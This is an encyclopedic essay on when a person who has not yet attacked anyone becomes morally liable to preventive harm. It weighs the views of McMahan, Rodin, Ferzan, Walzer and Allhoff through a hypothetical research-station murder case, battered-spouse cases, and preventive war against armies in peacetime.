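# Moral liability to preventive harm for people who have not yet acted

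## What it means to be liable to preventive harm

In moral philosophy, a person is liable to defensive harm when others would not wrong them by harming them to avert a threat. Writers on war, self-defence and criminal law use the idea mainly to explain why a victim may fight back against an attacker. The idea is harder to apply to preventive harm, which is done to someone now because of what they will do later. Philosophers disagree about how early a person can lose the right to object to such harm.

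Suppose the last plane of the season leaves an Antarctic research station on Thursday, and nothing can land there again for eight months. Twelve people are staying for the winter. One of them, a mechanic, will kill the station's doctor in July unless somebody stops him, but by Thursday he has not attacked anyone. The station leader could handcuff him and put him on the plane, in which case he would lose his job and spend some time in custody. Once the plane leaves, nobody can remove him from the station or lock him up there. Would the leader wrong the mechanic by forcing him onto the plane? If shooting him were the only way to stop him, would the leader wrong him by doing that?

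This description leaves out what the mechanic has done so far, and most of the disagreement is about that. Perhaps he has already hidden a knife. Perhaps he has made up his mind and done nothing about it. Or he likes the doctor, and has no idea that he will ever want to hurt her. (Whether his liability depends on the facts or on the evidence that the leader has is a separate dispute.)

### Four grounds for harming someone

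In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan names four grounds that might justify killing a person intentionally: the person deserves to be killed, has consented to it, or is liable to it, or killing them is the lesser evil. These grounds also apply to smaller harms such as confinement.

If the mechanic deserved to suffer, that would be a reason to harm him even if no good came of it. Retributivists believe this is true of murderers, but the mechanic has not murdered anyone. McMahan, writing about preventive war, thinks it "verges on incoherence" to justify a response to anticipated harm as retribution. If the mechanic has been plotting, he may deserve some harm for that. But how much he deserved would depend on what he had done by Thursday, and the amount need not match the harm required to keep the doctor alive.

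Consent does not justify harming him either, because he has not given any. If he dreaded the winter and asked to go home, his consent would be enough to justify sending him. Some just-war theorists argue that soldiers consent to attack by taking up the role, but McMahan knows of none who extends this to soldiers on their home bases in peacetime. A civilian who will one day turn violent has not taken up any such role.

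That leaves liability and lesser evil. Both justify a harm by the other harm it is meant to prevent, so both can at least make sense before a wrong has happened.

Saying that the mechanic is liable to removal means that he has lost his right not to be removed, provided that removing him is a necessary and proportionate way to protect the doctor. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, treats this as a matter of justice in distributing harm. Someone is going to be harmed, and if the mechanic is responsible for that, the harm should fall on him. Liability therefore changes with circumstances in a way that desert does not. If the doctor changes her plans and flies out herself, and nobody else is in danger, the mechanic is not liable to any harm, whatever he deserves. Conversely, a driver distracted for a moment by her phone may be liable to lethal force if nothing else will save the pedestrian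 in front of her, though she certainly does not deserve to die.

A lesser-evil justification overrides the person's right without removing it. In the standard illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people, although it will then kill a workman on the side track. The workman has done nothing to lose his right, but it is overridden by the need to save the five.

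Harming a liable person does not wrong him, and he has no claim to compensation. Someone harmed as the lesser evil is wronged, even if justifiably, and is owed compensation. So a leader who removes a mechanic who is not liable should at least make up his lost pay. A liable mechanic may not resist being handcuffed, but philosophers disagree about whether one who is not liable may.

Liability also changes how the numbers count. Shooting the mechanic to save the doctor kills one person to save one, which may be acceptable if he is liable but cannot be justified as a lesser evil. McMahan holds that when people who are not liable die as a side effect, those saved must outnumber them, and that when their deaths are the means of rescue, those saved must outnumber them substantially. No such rule protects liable attackers, and a victim may kill several of them to save herself. Many philosophers are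 reluctant to accept that there is no upper limit, especially when the attackers are only partly to blame. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a limit is hard to explain if each attacker, taken alone, is liable to death.

Uncertainty sharpens the contrast between liability and lesser-evil justifications in preventive cases. The harm one inflicts is more or less certain, but one has to discount the harm one hopes to avert by the chance that it would never have happened. McMahan concludes that lesser-evil grounds alone could justify a preventive war only if the stakes were close to apocalyptic. It is much easier to justify a few weeks in custody to prevent a probable murder on those grounds. Defenders of preventive harm therefore have a greater need to appeal to liability as the harm becomes more severe.

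Rodin (2011) argues in *Justifying Harm* that the two grounds are, at root, forms of one proportionality relationship between the same variables. Others use "liable" more broadly, to cover any burden a person has a duty to bear, however the duty arose, as when people are liable to pay tax. In that sense, the mechanic might be liable without having done anything. The timing is a real problem only in McMahan's narrower sense, in which a person loses a right through something he has done.

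### Necessity and proportionality

A harm is necessary when no less harmful means would avert the threat about as well. If the leader can put the mechanic on the plane, shooting him is unnecessary. For McMahan, this condition is part of liability itself, so the mechanic keeps his right not to be shot as long as handcuffing him would be enough. Deciding what counts as "about as well" takes some judgement. The leader may have to choose a plan that is very slightly less likely to save the doctor but much safer for the other ten people on the station.

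McMahan distinguishes necessity from proportionality, which people often confuse, by what one compares. Testing necessity means comparing a defensive act with other ways of avoiding the same harm, including negotiation and retreat, while testing proportionality means comparing it with doing nothing. When an act is proportionate but unnecessary, the victim can avoid the harm some other way. When it is necessary but disproportionate, she has to put up with the harm, as when someone could avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher.

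Proportionality also has two forms, depending on who is harmed. Narrow proportionality limits the harm one may do to a liable person. On McMahan's account, this limit depends on how much unjustified harm the person would otherwise cause and how responsible he is for the threat. It need not equal the harm averted, since a person can be liable to be killed to stop him from culpably torturing someone, even if he would have left the victim alive. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable. Suppose the plane has one free seat and a cook with appendicitis needs it. If the mechanic takes the seat, the harm to the cook falls under wide proportionality, and only a much greater good could justify it.

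A liability justification and a lesser-evil justification can both apply to the same person. Suppose the mechanic's share of responsibility makes him liable to one month in custody, but the doctor will be safe only if the mechanic is held for eight. Liability justifies one of those months, but the other seven need a lesser-evil justification, and he could claim compensation for them. Such combinations are likely to be common in preventive cases, where the responsibility is often slight and the danger large.

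A defender measures force against the harm it will prevent, whereas a judge measures punishment against a past wrong. What an attacker did last year affects the proportionality of defence only as evidence of what he intends and can do next. So the mere fact that the mechanic has hurt nobody yet does not make it disproportionate to stop him, though it may still show that he is not liable in the first place.

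### Defence, pre-emption and prevention

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan uses "defence" alone for force that repels an attack in progress, "pre-emptive defence" for force that stops an imminent attack, and "preventive defence" for force that stops a future attack that is not yet imminent. Pulling the mechanic off the doctor in July would be defence, tackling him at her door would be pre-emptive defence, and putting him on Thursday's plane is preventive defence.

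Politicians have had reasons to blur the distinction between pre-emption and prevention. The United Nations Charter allows states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether this leaves room for pre-emption, but preventive war is plainly illegal. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration nonetheless committed to acting "preemptively" against threats whose time and place were uncertain. McMahan objects that the administration was claiming a right of prevention under a more respectable name.

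He also argues, however, that in one sense all defence is preventive, since even a victim who is fighting off an attack can avert only the blows still to come. Those blows are not certain, because the attacker may be incompetent, repent or fall ill, but an attack is strong evidence that harm is likely. A threat that is months away can sometimes be more likely to result in harm than an attack under way, or can have greater expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). If only the danger to the victim mattered, an imminent attack would have no special status.

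This shows that prevention is closely related to defence, but not that anyone is liable. McMahan himself notes that a case for prevention based entirely on the danger to the potential victim omits what the target has done to lose his protection. He compares this to punishment, where someone could consistently believe that the sole purpose of prison is to protect the public from future crimes and that only people who have committed a crime may be sent there.

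### Responsibility and culpability

If the target must have done something, we can ask whether the act must have been blameworthy. Philosophers distinguish responsibility from culpability, which ordinary speech treats as the same. A woman with a permit burns brushwood on a damp, still morning, with a hose at her side. A freak gust carries embers onto the thatched roof next door, where a man is asleep. She is responsible for the danger to him because she chose to light a fire, knowing that fires occasionally get out of control, but nobody could sensibly blame her. If she had lit the same fire in a dry gale because she couldn't be bothered to wait, she would also be culpable. If lightning had lit the pile, she would be neither responsible nor culpable.

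In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) uses "responsibility" in a sense that does not imply fault, which he concedes is eccentric. He thinks responsibility in this sense can be enough for liability, and that excuses such as duress or blameless ignorance reduce the maximum harm a person can be liable to without removing liability altogether. Defenders of a culpability account reply that only blameworthy people lose their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics think a small foreseeable risk combined with very bad luck is not enough to outweigh the prohibition on killing.

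The difference between responsibility and culpability matters more in preventive cases than in ordinary self-defence. A man swinging a hammer at someone is usually both responsible and culpable. Months or years before an attack, a person may be responsible without being culpable, because he may have made a decent choice, such as joining an army, that foreseeably puts him in a position to do wrong later.

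### How early liability might begin

Between having a dangerous character and striking a blow there are several stages at which somebody might step in.

| Stage | The mechanic |
|---|---|
| Disposition | He would kill under certain pressures, and the winter will supply them. The idea has not crossed his mind. |
| Deliberation | He is seriously considering whether to kill the doctor. |
| Intention | He has decided to, and has done nothing about it. |
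| Preparation | He has copied her door key and hidden a knife. |
| Imminent attack | He is outside her door with the knife. |
| Attack | He is stabbing her. |

People do not always move up the scale in order. A man may copy a key before he has decided what to use it for. By Thursday the mechanic can have reached preparation at most. If the mechanic has only the disposition, the leader would be acting solely on a prediction about someone who has formed no intention and taken no step toward the wrong. In *Moral Liability to ‘Crime-Preventing Neurointervention’*, McMahan denies that such a prediction could make anyone liable, even if it were certain to come true.

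Views differ on where on the scale liability starts. Traditional just-war theory and the law of self-defence hold that it starts with the attack or, at the earliest, when an attack is imminent. McMahan places it as early as intention or even deliberation, since each raises the victim's risk and the person is responsible for that increase. *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, by the legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2011), places it where a dangerous person begins a course of criminal conduct, which for the mechanic presumably means preparation. On a fourth view, others may confine a dangerous person who is not yet liable and has kept all his rights, as they might quarantine the carrier of a disease, if the harm they avert is great enough.

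## The view that an attack must have begun or be imminent

Most traditional just-war theorists would say that the mechanic is not liable to any harm until July, when he attacks the doctor or is at least standing outside her door with the knife. Removing him on Thursday could be justified only as the lesser evil.

The obvious objection is that this view favours the killer over his victim, since Thursday is the last chance to save her. The view appeals because everyone keeps the same protection until they attack somebody, and nobody can lose it because of what others expect them to do.

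### Vitoria, Grotius and Walzer

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria stated an early and very strict version of this view in 1539. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Vitoria argued that a prince may not draw the sword against his own subjects unless they have done some wrong. Since a prince cannot have more authority over foreigners than over his subjects, he may not attack innocent foreigners either. Vitoria concluded that war has a just cause only "when harm has been inflicted".

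Taken literally, this forbids even pre-emption, but Vitoria's argument does not support so strict a conclusion. Princes punished plotters as well as murderers, so the comparison with subjects shows only that foreigners must have done something wrong before a prince may attack them, not that the wrong must be an attack. Vitoria also treated war as a kind of punishment, which is not how most people now think of defence.

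In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that a person may strike first at someone who is reaching for a weapon with a clear intention to kill, but that fear of another's intentions is not enough. Nearly every state has some reason to fear a neighbour, so a right to attack out of fear would permit attacks on almost anyone.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer loosened the rule further in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thinks a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", even if the attack is not yet imminent. The other side must clearly intend to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. By this standard, the leader could have a case on Thursday if the mechanic has copied the key and hidden a knife. Those acts show intention and preparation, and waiting is risky because nobody can remove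 him once the plane has gone. A mere disposition to violence would not meet the standard, because it involves neither intention nor preparation.

Walzer objects to acting any earlier because of the people who would be killed. He says that a state that goes to war over hostility that is not yet evident will be charged with attacking "soldiers who were themselves engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". They are repairing trucks or eating lunch on their home base. They may be an invading army next year, but nothing they are doing now would explain why they have lost the right not to be bombed.

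Opponents of preventive war also worry that if states accepted it, two rivals would each have a reason to strike first, and aggressors would have a ready excuse. McMahan thinks this is perhaps the most compelling objection. But it is an objection to adopting a general rule, so it doesn't settle whether a particular target has kept his rights, and it has little bearing on the case of the twelve people at a research station.

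### Imminence as the mark of aggression

Many criminal-law scholars think imminence matters only because it shows that force is necessary. When an attack is seconds away, the victim has no time to call the police. On this view, force can be justified before an attack is imminent if the victim has to act then to prevent it. The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagines a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks it would be absurd to make the captive wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

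Ferzan replied in detail in *Defending Imminence* (2004), published the year after the invasion of Iraq. She thought the Bush administration's case for the war relied on the same reasoning as Robinson's. If necessity is the whole test, only the defender's need matters, and nothing in particular has to be true of the person he kills.

Ferzan's first example is an English case from 1884. Four men had been in a lifeboat for twenty days with almost nothing to eat when some of them killed and ate the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already close to death. Suppose that Parker had instead blamed one of the men, Dudley, for their situation and lunged at him with a knife. Killing Parker might have been equally necessary for Dudley's survival in both cases, but it would have been self-defence only if Parker was attacking. Otherwise it was what she calls self-preference, putting one's own life ahead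 of someone else's.

She then gives a case that she credits to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. A man is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always carries a gun and is quick on the draw. Sooner or later the wife will confess, and the friend will then kill the man before he can reach his own gun. The man's only chance of surviving is to shoot first. For now, the friend suspects nothing and wishes him no harm. Ferzan thinks that necessity alone does not justify shooting the friend today.

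She is also troubled by how a necessity test trades one person's life against another's. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will try to kill you, and you have a 70% chance of stopping him if you act now. Later, the chance that he will attack may rise to 70% and your chance of stopping him may fall to 30%. Acting now is safest for you, but there is a 70% chance that the person you kill was never going to attack you.

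Ferzan proposes that imminence is the *actus reus* of aggression. In criminal law, the *actus reus* is the outward act that a crime requires in addition to a guilty state of mind. She thinks of self-defence as a limited right to respond to aggression, and she thinks an imminent attack distinguishes an aggressor from someone who might become one. McMahan's objection that a distant threat is sometimes more likely to result in harm than an imminent one defeats anyone who values imminence as evidence of danger, but Ferzan does not value it for that reason.

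The case of the jealous friend is a good counterexample to necessity alone. It gives much less support to imminence, because the friend also has no intention, plan or preparations. People who think liability starts with any of these can agree that he is not liable. A defender of imminence needs a case in which someone has decided to kill, planned it and prepared for it, yet still seems to have kept all his rights. The mechanic with the hidden knife has done all of this, and it is far from obvious that he still has a right to stay at the station. By 2011, Ferzan herself no longer thought that liability required an imminent attack.

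### Attacks that have begun but will do their harm later

The Oxford philosopher David Rodin holds that an attack must have begun, though the harm need not be imminent. In the 2026 podcast episode *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, Gildea interviewed him about preventive war and the American-led war on Iran.

Rodin starts from people's equal rights not to be attacked by one another. Someone gains a right to use force against another person only when that person upsets this symmetry by a wrongful act for which he is responsible. But the act may come long before the harm. Rodin imagines someone pulling the lever of a machine that will kill its victim in a year. If the only chance to stop it is now, the victim may use force now. Likewise, if the mechanic has already poisoned a tin of food that the doctor will open in July, he is liable on Thursday, because he has done his part of the killing.

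Rodin contrasts this with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people because clairvoyants have foreseen their crimes. He thinks force against these people would be wrong even if the predictions were always right, since many of them have not yet formed the intention to commit a crime. In his own version of the jealous friend case, a husband is leafing through papers and has not yet found a letter about his wife's affair, which will make him murderous.

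Supporters of the war on Iran could reply that Iran had done more than this. Its leaders had spoken of destroying the United States, and it had been enriching uranium. They could argue that a declared intention combined with active preparation is already a wrong, much like the crime of conspiracy.

Rodin answers with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. Suppose a state becomes liable by declaring an intention to attack and preparing to do so. Then any state with an official doctrine of preventive war, such as the one the United States adopted in 2002, is also liable, because it has declared that it will attack in certain circumstances and has planned for it. Its enemy may therefore be justified in preparing to attack it, and if those preparations are justified, they are not the wrong that was supposed to justify preventive war.

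Gildea suggested that one side's threat might be just and the other's unjust. Rodin replied that each side can plausibly claim that its own threat is the just one. If two suspicious states arm against each other step by step, it is very hard to say which upset the balance.

This is a good reason to distrust governments that claim to be acting preventively. McMahan makes a related complaint about the Iraq war. The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its hostile rhetoric, and critics pointed out that all three charges applied equally well to the United States. But the paradox does not rule out liability for preparation. A plan to strike only at unjust aggressors is different from a plan for unjust aggression, even if outsiders struggle to tell them apart. That difficulty does not arise at the research station, because the doctor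 is not plotting against anyone. If hiding a knife to kill her with is enough for liability, only the mechanic is liable.

Rodin's conditions for a just war on Iran also seem looser than his general view. He first says that Iran would need to have initiated an unjust attack on the United States or another state. He says most just-war theorists would accept necessary and proportionate action against the attacks Iran had sponsored on Israel and on American troops. But he adds that a war to stop an Iranian nuclear weapon would need evidence that Iran had one or was very close to having one, and that it was very likely to try to use it. He thinks no such evidence existed, and that the inspections deal negotiated under Obama was a less harmful alternative.

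A state that has built a bomb and will probably use it has not yet begun an attack, so Rodin's nuclear condition is closer to Walzer's idea of a sufficient threat than to the requirement that an attack has begun. If Rodin allows force against such a state, he needs a reason not to allow it against a mechanic who has hidden a knife and will probably use it.

### Why wait if force is necessary now?

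Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, questions why anyone should have to satisfy both the necessity and imminence requirements. If force is necessary, it is the victim's only way to survive, so she will die if she has to wait until the attack is also imminent. Allhoff concludes that imminence is only a rough guide to necessity, and that we should ignore it when only one of the two is met.

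In one of Allhoff's cases, Carl is repairing the outside of a space station, held by a tether that Denise is about to disconnect. His suit has two days of life support. Allhoff thinks Carl may shoot her before she unties him, which he is able to do, even though his death is two days away. Ferzan and Rodin could both agree, since Denise's attack is imminent and only the death is delayed. Allhoff accepts this as a reasonable interpretation but prefers to say that the danger is the death itself. The case is a problem for American statutes that require death or serious injury to be imminent, but it does not show that someone can be liable before an attack is about to begin.

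Allhoff's example of a terrorist training camp is a better test. The recruits are young and will not be ready to attack for a decade. They will leave the camp tomorrow and soon become sleeper agents in American society. A drone could destroy the camp tonight, and Allhoff stipulates that nothing else will prevent the killings. He would allow the strike.

Even readers who agree may be responding to more than necessity, since the recruits have joined a terrorist group and are training to kill. Suppose the people in range tonight are instead schoolchildren whom the group will recruit in five years, and there will never be another chance to stop them. The strike would be just as necessary, but far fewer people would think it permissible. The children have not done anything yet, and that seems to matter a great deal.

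The case of the jealous friend raises the same problem. Allhoff doubts that killing the friend would ever be necessary, because the man could move to another state or ask the police for protection. But if we assume he has no alternative, Allhoff accepts that the man may shoot, because he finds it implausible that anyone "must sit around and wait for death".

Dudley could have said the same in the lifeboat. Allhoff is writing about the legal rule and deliberately sets aside its moral foundations, so he need not claim that the friend is liable. Perhaps a court should be lenient with a man who kills to escape certain death, but that does not show that the friend has lost his right to life merely because someone else would be safer without him. Killing him also cannot be the lesser evil if it ends one life to save one other.

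### The sleeping husband

An imminence requirement is hardest to defend when a battered woman kills her husband in his sleep. Allhoff describes the case of Judy Norman, whose husband had for years abused her, including by burning her, throwing hot coffee over her and forcing her into prostitution. The violence was getting worse, and he had threatened to kill her. When the police came, she was too afraid of him to file a complaint. One night, while he slept, she took their grandchild to a neighbour's house, came back with a pistol and shot him three times in the head. In 1989 the North Carolina Supreme Court agreed that the jury should not be allowed to consider self-defence, partly because she was in no imminent danger.

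Allhoff thinks the issue is whether she could have escaped another way. She had been able to walk to the neighbour's house, but after years of abuse she may have felt she had no way out of the relationship. He is not sure that her claim should fail. Ferzan stresses how hard leaving can be. A woman may have no money and no shelter nearby, the police cannot guard her all the time, and attempts to leave have been particularly deadly.

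Ferzan does not think most of these cases count against the imminence requirement. A woman whose husband will not let her leave is a hostage, even while he sleeps. The aggression is already going on, so she does not have to wait for the next beating before responding. Robinson's kidnap victim can act early for the same reason. This is a good answer, provided the woman really is a captive. If she could leave safely, killing him would not be necessary anyway.

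McMahan agrees that captivity can justify defensive killing, but doubts that it explains every case. He imagines a violently jealous soldier who will leave in two days for a year's service overseas. The soldier is drunk and menacing, and has threatened to beat his wife if she tries to leave the house. He has not yet attacked her, but he is convinced that she will be unfaithful while he is away, and she reasonably fears for her life. Killing him only to escape two days of captivity would be disproportionate, but McMahan thinks she could be justified in killing him in his sleep because the captivity and the danger of death are together serious enough.

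If McMahan is right, a threat that is not imminent can help to determine how much force is proportionate, as long as the person is already doing something wrong. That wrong has to be one that could justify some defensive force, and it has to make him responsible for the risk of a later attack. If the husband were only cheating on his taxes, his wife could not kill him for what he might do later. Holding her captive meets both conditions, since it makes it easier for him to kill her and is evidence that he might. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships before the Six-Day War of 1967 may have been a similar offence. The closure would not have justified a war by itself, but it might have done so in combination with the threat of an Egyptian attack.

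Ferzan could accept much of this, since the husband is already an aggressor, but it weakens the case for waiting. Once a lesser wrong has made someone liable, a killing still weeks away can increase the force one may use against him. That makes it harder to explain why hiding a knife for that killing could not itself make him liable.

### Soldiers in peacetime

The mechanic will do the killing himself, but in a war the people who plan an attack are usually political leaders, and the people who die in a preventive strike are mostly soldiers who may know nothing about the plan. Walzer's charge is persuasive because these soldiers are not threatening anyone. McMahan argues that traditional just-war theorists cannot use this point without giving up another of their beliefs.

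Traditional just war theorists hold that soldiers are legitimate targets because they pose a threat, and that civilians are "innocent" in the sense of being unthreatening. They also hold that a soldier who obeys the rules of war does nothing wrong by fighting, even if his country's cause is unjust. When pilots begin an unjust war by bombing foreign soldiers asleep in their barracks, these theorists condemn the leaders who ordered the attack, but McMahan knows of none who condemns the pilots for taking part.

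If people become liable by posing a threat, the sleeping soldiers were not liable. In that case, the pilots killed people who still had their rights, and were wrong to take part in the attack even though they hit only a military target. If traditional theorists insist that the soldiers were liable, they must accept that something other than posing a threat made them so. Opponents of preventive war can then no longer object simply that its victims posed no threat.

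Membership of an army is not enough to make a person liable to attack. If it were, someone could walk onto a base in peacetime and attack a person in uniform without wronging them. Limiting the permission to foreign soldiers acting on orders does not help, because they would wrong the person too. So perhaps members of an army are liable to attack only by enemy soldiers, and only during a war.

Liability would then depend on whether there was a war, which can be determined by facts that have nothing to do with the victims. If the attacking state's leaders meant only to test their missiles, and were too obtuse to realise that they were doing anything more, the soldiers who died might not have died in a war, and so might not have been liable. If the other state responds with diplomacy and no war follows, its restraint would turn what might have been legitimate killings into murders. McMahan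 calls these powers "moral alchemy", since they change what the dead were liable to without changing anything the dead had done. It is also unclear why belonging to an army should matter so much, when many members pose no threat even in wartime and are not responsible for what the others do.

Some theorists defend the distinction between soldiers and civilians as a convention that limits the damage of war if everyone follows it. McMahan rejects this view partly because it makes a person's moral status depend on external circumstances. He also doubts that the most useful convention would make every soldier and no civilian a legitimate target.

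Someone who opposes preventive war can escape the dilemma by accepting that the pilots act wrongly, but must then give up the traditional belief that soldiers may fight in an unjust war as long as they obey the rules of war. Rodin and other revisionist just-war theorists, who judge killing in war by the rights of the individuals involved, do not need that belief. They can say that the pilots violate the sleeping soldiers' rights, and that a preventive strike on the same barracks would too.

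McMahan is himself a revisionist, but he argues that some peacetime soldiers may be liable to preventive attack because they chose to enlist and would probably obey an order to fight unjustly. On this view, they are liable because of a choice that contributed to the danger, even though they have not yet attacked anyone.

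## The view that responsibility for a raised risk is enough

McMahan thinks a person can be liable to preventive harm once he is responsible for making it more likely that someone will be wrongly killed, even if he has not attacked anyone or hidden a knife.

McMahan's argument extends his view of liability as justice in distributing harm. Suppose the mechanic has decided to kill the doctor. His decision has raised the chance that someone at the station will murder her from almost zero to high. On Thursday the leader can either harm the mechanic or leave the doctor exposed to that risk all winter. McMahan thinks the mechanic should bear the harm because he is responsible for the leader having only these options.

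On this view, the risk is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If the mechanic has told nobody about his decision, the doctor is in greater danger even though she feels safe. If he has decided nothing and the cook spreads a rumour that he has, the doctor will be frightened, but the mechanic will not be liable.

### Captivity, planning and intention

In 2006, McMahan considered three types of case. He started with the jealous soldier who holds his wife captive and may later kill her, where he thought liability was most obvious. He thought liability was clearest when the later attack would be part of the same threatening sequence as the present offence, but he left open whether a looser connection would be enough.

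He applies the same reasoning to Iraq. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but if Saddam Hussein's government had had a large arsenal of them, it would have been violating the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War in 1991. That violation alone would not have justified a war. But the weapons would have made a later unjust attack possible and been serious evidence that one was coming, so Iraq might have been liable to preventive attack by the countries it endangered.

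People who think that liability requires some present aggression can accept the captor case, but they will find the Paralysis Case harder to accept. You have an illness like Guillain-Barré syndrome that will start to paralyse you in about a week, completely but temporarily. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to a confederate, and in his house you find a diary that sets out the details and says that the likelihood of being caught will not deter him. You foolishly leave the diary behind. When the police interview him, he uses his experience as a psychiatrist to persuade them that your illness has made you paranoid. You cannot hide elsewhere, because only one hospital has the equipment to keep you alive, and you cannot hire a bodyguard.

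McMahan thinks you may kill him before the paralysis begins. His planning is strong evidence that he will attack, and it is also the first stage of a series of acts that he intends to end in your death. That is why the harm should fall on him, whereas a child born with a murderer's genes might be just as dangerous but has done nothing to become liable. Laws against conspiracy similarly treat planning as a wrong.

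As an international parallel, McMahan cites Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. An official Baghdad newspaper had stated that the reactor was meant for use against Israel, and once it was running, nobody could have bombed it without releasing a catastrophic amount of radioactive material. The raid is a poor test of liability, though, because it can be permissible to destroy a reactor even if nobody has lost their right to life. Israel targeted a building, and chose a Sunday because the French engineers would be away.

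McMahan then removes the planning from the Paralysis Case. In this variant, your enemy has only formed the intention to kill you once you are paralysed. He tells you about it because he wants you to know that he has beaten you, and you are certain he isn't bluffing. McMahan argues that the announcement matters only as evidence, not because it is a threatening act. If you had learned of the intention in some other way, you would face the same choice between killing him and remaining in danger. McMahan concludes that forming and keeping an intention, which are both mental acts, can be enough to make a person liable to lethal force.

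McMahan admits that this is unorthodox. Criminal law does not punish an intention on its own, and traditional just-war theory requires at least an imminent attack. Catholic moral theory, the main historical source of just-war theory, holds that a person can do wrong merely by intending something. But he knows of no Catholic theorist who concluded that others may therefore use force against that person.

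### Deliberation

In 2013, McMahan argued that a person can become liable even before he has made up his mind. Suppose there was almost no chance that anyone would murder a woman until a man started seriously considering it. While he deliberates, the probability rises to 10 percent. McMahan thinks that even deliberating about murder is blameworthy. He asks why, if the only chance to intervene is now, an innocent person should have to bear a 10 percent risk of being murdered in order to spare the person who wrongfully created that risk.

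If the mechanic is seriously thinking of killing the doctor, this is a good argument for putting him on the plane, because losing his job and spending some time in custody is not much compared with a one-in-ten chance of her death. It is a much weaker argument for shooting him. Nine out of ten people in his position would never kill anyone, so shooting all ten would save one life on average. The leader could not defend that as the lesser evil, and would have to claim that all ten were liable to be killed.

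In his 2006 chapter, McMahan required the risk to be high enough to make killing proportionate, and the later example does not establish that 10 percent is high enough. It is unfair to make the doctor bear the whole risk for the mechanic's sake, but it does not follow that the mechanic should suffer certain death for the doctor's.

Deliberating may also be blameless in some cases. Suppose the mechanic lies awake on Wednesday night, considers killing the doctor, and by breakfast has rejected the idea for good. On McMahan's view, he could have been liable during those few hours, even though deliberating led him to the right decision. McMahan could reply that a decent person does not treat murder as an open question. That seems right about a man coolly weighing the advantages, but less so about a man struggling with an impulse he hates.

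### Is a mental act enough?

McMahan has to count forming an intention as something a person does, because he thinks people become liable only through what they have done. This is a reasonable way to describe a decision. The mechanic can decide for or against killing the doctor, and we can ask him to justify his choice. As McMahan points out, both the law and ordinary morality treat mental states as highly relevant to responsibility. Moods and sudden thoughts are different, since people often cannot help having them.

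It is less clear how to measure the risk that a mental act adds. McMahan stipulates that the risk was close to zero before the potential murderer had the idea. But even before the mechanic at the research station thought of killing the doctor, he was going to do it unless somebody stopped him, so a perfect forecaster would have put her risk at 100 percent all along. If we measured the increase in risk from one moment to the next, the mechanic's decision would add nothing, and the most predictable murderers would be the least responsible for the danger.

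McMahan could avoid this result by comparing the doctor's risk with what it would have been if the mechanic had rejected the idea. By that measure, the mechanic's decision greatly raises the risk, however predictable it was. The comparison also helps to explain why a mere disposition is not enough for liability. A man who has never thought about killing anyone has not made a choice to compare with a better one.

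### Soldiers who have only enlisted

The leaders who plan an unjust war resemble the enemy with the diary. In 2006, McMahan doubted that soldiers who knew nothing of the plan were also liable. These soldiers would probably take part in an unjust attack later, but they had not even formed a wrongful intention.

He considered whether soldiers might be liable because they are disposed to obey any order to fight, just or unjust, but rejected this as far too permissive. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many ordinary volunteers would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. If a disposition to obey wrongful orders were enough, most people would be liable to preventive attack.

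McMahan thought enlistment was a more promising basis for liability. Once a government begins to plan an unjust war, its soldiers contribute to the danger by being available to fight, even if they don't know about the plan. He found this plausible, but accepted it only for the sake of argument. He also thought that conscripts unaware of the plan would bear very little responsibility, and that soldiers who would leave the army before the war would bear none. A preventive war would inevitably target people who were hardly liable or not liable at all.

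McMahan was more confident in his 2007 reply to the political scientist Michael Doyle's lectures on preventive war. *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* proposes two conditions that are together enough to make soldiers liable in peacetime. They must have chosen to enlist, or to let the state conscript them, and their leaders must be preparing to order them to fight an unjust war. In a long war against an aggressor with universal conscription, the enemy's high-school pupils will be at the front within a few years, but they are not liable now because they have not yet chosen to join.

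McMahan accepted that this makes liability strict, meaning that it requires no fault. Suppose two neighbouring countries have armies. The first has no recent history of aggression, and its soldiers reasonably expected to fight only in just wars. The second has recently attacked several neighbours, and its soldiers had good reason to expect further attacks. But the first country's leaders are now secretly plotting an attack, while the second country's leaders have decided to stop. On McMahan's account, only the first country's soldiers are liable, which he called bad moral luck.

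McMahan tried to soften the result by making liability a matter of degree. If two governments were plotting aggression, soldiers who should have expected it would be more responsible than soldiers who had no reason to suspect it. A preventive war that was barely proportionate against the first army would be disproportionate against the second. He still described his solution as neither as complete nor as satisfactory as one would like.

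By 2013, McMahan had settled on three conditions for soldiers' liability: they have chosen to be in the military, they would obey an order to fight, and their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war of aggression unless someone prevents it. When such an order is coming, he wrote, "most of them are liable to attack", provided that nothing else would stop them as effectively.

McMahan also applied this to domestic repression. While he was revising the chapter, the Syrian army was killing protesters. Suppose you learn one evening that President Assad has ordered a unit to attack parts of the city of Hama, that the soldiers will receive the order in the morning, and that you can stop them only by attacking during the night. McMahan thinks the soldiers would be liable to that attack.

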